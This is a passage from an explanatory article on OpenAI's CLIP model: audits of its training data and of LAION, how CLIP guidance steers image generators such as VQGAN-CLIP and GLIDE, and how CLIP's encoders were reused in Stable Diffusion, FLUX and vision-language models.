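Without WIT, researchers could measure CLIP's biases but could not trace them to particular images or texts. To study how data shapes such models, they had to use other collections. For example, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues compared six public sources to find out what makes CLIP robust to unfamiliar kinds of images, and found that the results varied substantially with the source.

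By contrast, anyone could check LAION's datasets for problems. Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M within weeks of its release and found that harmless queries, including words for nationalities and female relatives, returned pornography and images of rape. They also found that 34% of entries with "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, in the caption had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address, as did 28% of entries with "Latina" in the caption. The images are stronger evidence than these percentages, which may be too high. If the search counted parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo" and "hotel".

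In 2023 the researcher David Thiel found thousands of images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, partly by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse material. LAION took the dataset down that December. In August 2024, after removing 2,236 links to suspected material, it rereleased the dataset as Re-LAION-5B. OpenAI mentions no comparable check of WIT in the model card. Its choice of websites may have kept such images out, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

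To examine what CLIP filtering removes, Hong and colleagues applied ViT-L/14 to DataComp's 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-scoring 30%, as the benchmark's creators had done. Texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than texts with other identity terms. In a sample of 11,000 images that showed one face, the faces that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. English texts passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all texts, which is unsurprising for a model trained on English.

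The filter passed images that the researchers' method associated with Black people more often than those it associated with white people, so it did not always favour the majority. Hong and colleagues caution that they inferred gender and race with imperfect software, and that some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt-text. Even so, anyone who trains a model on the filtered data gets a different mix of people from the one on the web, and would not know it without an audit like this.

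### The case for withholding

Publishing a dataset makes such audits possible, but it also spreads whatever the dataset contains. Before December 2023, anyone could download LAION-5B's list of addresses, including those that led to images of abuse, and LAION could not recall the copies. People who delete a photograph from a website may not know that researchers have already saved it. Birhane and colleagues welcomed the chance to examine LAION-400M, but concluded that the potential long-term harm of releasing it under such a permissive licence outweighed the benefits. They suggested considering a licence restricted to non-commercial research. LAION strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, but developers soon trained commercial image generators on it.

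These are good reasons not to put 400 million pictures online, and better ones than OpenAI gave. They do not explain why OpenAI also withheld the names of the websites and the list of queries, which contain no pictures. OpenAI could have let a few outside researchers examine WIT privately, as it had let four partners study the full GPT-2 before releasing the model.

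## How the released weights were used to generate images

OpenAI announced CLIP on the same day as DALL-E, a model that makes images from text. It released CLIP's weights but kept DALL-E's image generator private. CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match, so it cannot generate images by itself. But within a day outsiders had found that they could use its scores to steer other people's image generators. Stable Diffusion later used only CLIP's text encoder, to process prompts.

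### What OpenAI withheld of DALL-E

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the model treats a caption and an image as one sequence of up to 1,280 tokens, 256 for the text and 1,024 for the image. A transformer with 12 billion parameters predicts the image tokens one at a time, and a separate network, the discrete VAE, turns them into pixels. For each caption in its announcement, OpenAI generated 512 images, ranked them with CLIP and showed the top 32.

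OpenAI released only the discrete VAE from DALL-E. Its GitHub repository *DALL-E*, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 23 February 2021, does not include the transformer. Outsiders could turn tokens into a picture but lacked the part that chooses tokens to match a caption, so they used CLIP instead. ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, an account of the early art scene around CLIP, reports that Ryan Murdock was posting pictures made this way less than eight hours after the release.

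The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits DALL-E with starting a trend of closed image generators, which Google followed with Imagen and Parti. OpenAI wrote in January 2021 that such models could affect society broadly and that it planned to study their biases and their effect on jobs. The harm tests it published for CLIP covered classification, surveillance and identification, but not image generation.

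### How CLIP guidance works

CLIP guidance steers an image generator by repeatedly changing the image so that CLIP scores it closer to a prompt. The generator must be one that turns a list of numbers, z, into an image. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the best-known version, which starts from a random image and repeats four steps:

1. The generator G turns z into an image.
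2. CLIP's image encoder f embeds the image, and its text encoder g embeds the prompt c.
3. The program measures the distance d between the two embeddings and computes its gradient, which gives the effect on d of a small change to each number in z.
4. The program moves every number in z a small step in the direction that shortens the distance.

In its simplest form, the update is

z ← z − η ∇_z d( f(G(z)), g(c) )²

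where d is the angle between the embeddings and η sets the size of the step. Crowson and colleagues ran 400 steps per image. Nothing is learned along the way: the weights of CLIP and the generator stay fixed, and only z changes.

The release of the weights mattered because computing the gradient requires working backwards through every layer of CLIP's image encoder. If OpenAI had offered CLIP only as an online service that returned scores, users would have had to change z by trial and error, which is far slower.

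The simple version works badly, because the gradient from a single image is noisy. At every step, Crowson and colleagues therefore made many altered copies of the image. They cropped each copy at random, then flipped or tilted it, shifted its colours and added noise. They averaged the loss over all K copies:

L(z) = (1/K) Σₖ d( f(Aₖ(G(z))), g(c) )² + α · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ²

Here Aₖ is the k-th random alteration. A picture of a waterfall usually still shows a waterfall after cropping, so a change that improves the score of most copies is more likely to be a real change in the subject. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the N numbers in z small, which removes patches of unwanted texture.

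The program looks for any image that scores well, and some of these images look wrong to people. Clutter and repeated objects are common faults, and Crowson and colleagues found that shifting and rotating copies of the image reduced both. This doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that CLIP learned to pick the right caption for real photographs, not to recognise a well-made picture.

### From Big Sleep to VQGAN-CLIP

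Murdock released the first widely used program of this kind, Big Sleep, in January 2021. Ecosyste.ms dates a packaged version, which runs with a single typed command, to 18 January, 13 days after CLIP's release. Big Sleep uses BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, which is trained to make images that a second network mistakes for real ones. *Generative Search Engines* (2021), which Murdock wrote with Colton, Smith and others, treats the method as a search through the images the generator can make.

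That spring Murdock and Katherine Crowson separately replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator from Heidelberg University. Murdock tried VQGAN with RN50x4, a CLIP checkpoint that OpenAI had released in March for research into the model's neurons. Crowson published her code in April.

Users also found that wording changed the style. It took them several months to discover that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a video game engine, made pictures look much more realistic. ML Berkeley suggests that CLIP had seen many game images with such captions. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the dataset was private.

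VQGAN-CLIP has only 227 million parameters and needed no training beyond that of its two parts. It fits on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, including those Google lends free through its Colab service. But it is slow, because it runs the generator and CLIP hundreds of times for each image. On the same hardware, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per image, while the small public version of GLIDE, a later OpenAI generator, took about 10. Training that version of GLIDE had used roughly 19,200 processor-hours, so Crowson and colleagues estimated that it would use less processor time overall only after about 384,000 images.

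By April 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps offered VQGAN-CLIP, and people had used it over 10 million times across sites such as NightCafe and Wombo. OpenAI's model card rules out deployed uses such as these.

### Guided diffusion and GLIDE's comparison

Crowson and others next applied CLIP guidance to diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to images, a little at a time, and teach a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. CLIP can influence every step. In the notation of Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, the guided step is

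μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ( f(x) · g(c) )

where x is the noisy image, μ is the average of the slightly cleaner images the diffusion model would produce next, and Σ is their variance. The gradient shifts that average towards a better match with the prompt, and s sets the strength of the shift.

OpenAI's public CLIP models had never trained on noisy images, which made their gradients unreliable early in the process. For GLIDE, OpenAI therefore trained a new CLIP model on images with noise added. It compared guidance by this model with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP. In classifier-free guidance the diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_∅), and the program exaggerates the difference:

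ε̂ = ε_∅ + s · (ε_c − ε_∅)

People judged which of two images looked more like a photograph or matched the caption better. OpenAI collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Question | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fits the caption better? | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
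| Which looks more like a photograph? | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

By the Elo formula, these scores mean that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% on matching the caption. CLIP guidance would beat no guidance 69% of the time on matching the caption but only 52% on photorealism.

When OpenAI scored the images automatically with the public ViT-B/16, the ranking reversed, and CLIP guidance raised the score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that score well because of a model's errors, and the human judgements support this. If they were right, the CLIP model that guided the images probably shared some errors with the different CLIP model that scored them.

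CLIP's ranking of finished images had a similar bias. Without the ranking, people preferred DALL-E's image to GLIDE's 20% of the time for matching the caption and 16% of the time for photorealism. When OpenAI used CLIP to choose the best of many DALL-E images, the first figure rose to 31% and the second fell to 13%.

Crowson and colleagues later got the reverse result with the smaller GLIDE that OpenAI had made public. People rated how well images fitted the prompt on a scale of 1 to 5, and the small GLIDE scored 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance. VQGAN-CLIP scored 4.6. The small model had probably learned too little about the prompts to guide itself well, so CLIP could help it more. But the test had only 12 prompts, chosen by VQGAN-CLIP's developers, and OpenAI had refused them access to the full GLIDE and DALL-E models.

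OpenAI removed images of people, and many violent images and hate symbols, from the training data for the small GLIDE model it released. In tests, this model on its own produced no recognisable images of people. When OpenAI put it into Crowson's public program, where a public CLIP model guided it, the two models together produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. What CLIP had learned from its unfiltered data partly undid the filtering of GLIDE. However, the same CLIP model did about as well with a diffusion model that was already public, so releasing the small GLIDE added little to what people could already make.

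OpenAI applied the same standard to a new CLIP model, a noise-trained ViT-B that it released with GLIDE, separately from the nine main checkpoints. It found that this model was not significantly better than the public CLIP models at making violent images or images of people. Because this standard compares a new model with those already public, each release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI published no such comparison for ViT-L/14, which it released a month later.

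### Stable Diffusion's text encoder

In August 2022, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, first to researchers and then, on the 22nd, to everyone. The licence allowed commercial use. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) described the crucial difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing." Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, who had also developed VQGAN, as the leaders of the work.

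Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but not CLIP guidance. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by CompVis, the research group behind the model, identifies the encoder as the one from CLIP ViT-L/14, with its weights fixed. CLIP's image encoder plays no part in generating the picture, and the program never calculates how well the picture matches the prompt.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes 77 tokens, including a start marker and an end marker, so it cuts off longer prompts and pads shorter ones. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. When CLIP matches text to images, it uses only the vector at the end marker, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77, which keeps more of the detail in the prompt.

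The image network is a diffusion model with 860 million parameters, against 123 million in the text encoder. It works on a compressed version of the image. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than in the original. Many of the network's layers look up the prompt through cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define as

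Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(z), K = W_K · τ(y) and V = W_V · τ(y)

Here τ(y) stands for the 77 vectors from the text encoder, φ(z) for the network's current description of each position in the image, and d for the length of the vectors in Q and K. The three matrices W are learned. Each position in the image gets a query (a row of Q), and each token gets a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The softmax turns how well a query matches each of the 77 keys into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the 77 values. Where a horse is taking shape, for example, the token "horse" may get most of the weight.

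Training changed only the image network, which learned to predict the noise added to compressed images from LAION's English image-caption pairs, given CLIP's vectors for the captions. In the later versions, the developers left out the caption for 10% of the training examples so that users could apply classifier-free guidance, the method people had preferred in OpenAI's test. To make a picture, the program runs the text encoder once on the prompt and once on empty text, without using gradients from CLIP.

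OpenAI's weights also helped determine which images Stable Diffusion was trained on. LAION had selected the image-text pairs with ViT-B/32, and Stable Diffusion's developers narrowed them down with a model that predicts visual appeal from CLIP embeddings.

### How much depended on OpenAI's release

OpenAI released ViT-L/14 in January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's developers had alternatives, so the timing does not show that they were waiting for that checkpoint. RN50x16, public since July 2021, has a text encoder of the same size. That encoder may have been somewhat worse than ViT-L/14's because it was trained alongside a weaker image encoder.

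Rombach and colleagues could also have trained their own text encoder, as they had for a text-to-image model they described in December 2021, where the encoder learned together with the image network. With classifier-free guidance, that model scored 12.63 on FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). GLIDE scored 12.24 with about four times as many parameters. Training an encoder would not have required a prohibitive amount of computation either. CompVis reports 150,000 processor-hours for training Stable Diffusion, while OpenAI had trained all of ViT-L/14 in about 74,000 hours on older processors.

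The model card credits the idea of a fixed text encoder to Google's Imagen, from May 2022. Imagen used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. In Google's tests, T5-XXL and CLIP did about equally well on simple captions, but people preferred the images made with T5-XXL on a harder set of prompts. T5-XXL's encoder has about 4.6 billion parameters, five times as many as Stable Diffusion's image network. CLIP's text encoder was small enough to help keep the whole system within 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, the figure given in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

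In November 2022, three months after the first version, Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's developers had trained the new encoder on data from LAION, which had still used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model to filter it. ViT-B/32 had been public since January 2021, so holding back the larger models did not prevent others from training a replacement this way.

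OpenAI's encoder soon returned in SDXL, which used it together with a larger one from OpenCLIP (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Later image generators added language models and eventually dropped CLIP.

| Open-weight image model | Released | What encodes the prompt | Uses OpenAI's CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | No |
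| SDXL | July 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | The same two and T5-XXL | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | Yes |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | June 2025 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | Yes |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | No |
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters | No |
| FLUX.2 klein | January 2026 | Qwen3 | No |

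Rombach, Esser and other developers of Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models. In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies only one vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 supplies the details. The company stopped using CLIP in FLUX.2.

CLIP's training partly explains this change. A model can usually pick the right caption out of 32,768 without knowing which adjective belongs to which noun, because few of the wrong captions contain the same words in another order. According to Stable Diffusion's model card, the model has trouble with prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. The image network may be partly responsible, but its task is harder if the text encoder doesn't preserve which colour belongs to which object. CLIP's text encoder is also limited to 77 tokens, too few for long descriptions, which language models handle easily.

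Researchers still work on the older systems. *AI-T2I* (May 2026) applies a new method to Stable Diffusion, keeping the text encoder frozen. As the image forms, the method adjusts its compressed version so that each word's attention gathers in one place and overlaps less with that of other words. Like CLIP guidance, it changes the image step by step to better match the prompt, but it bases these changes on the cross-attention layers instead of a CLIP score.

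### CLIP in vision-language models

The image encoder was also widely used in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, uses the encoder from ViT-L/14@336px, the last checkpoint OpenAI released. The encoder divides a picture into 576 patches and produces a vector for each. A small network converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model writes the answer. Gwern's *'CLIP' directory* lists LLaVA-1.5 among hundreds of works related to CLIP, on subjects from robot arms to satellite images.

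ViT-L/14 had 6.4 million monthly downloads on OpenAI's Hugging Face page as of August 2026. This figure doesn't separate image generation from other uses. It also leaves out many copies of the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion is often distributed with the encoder included in its files.
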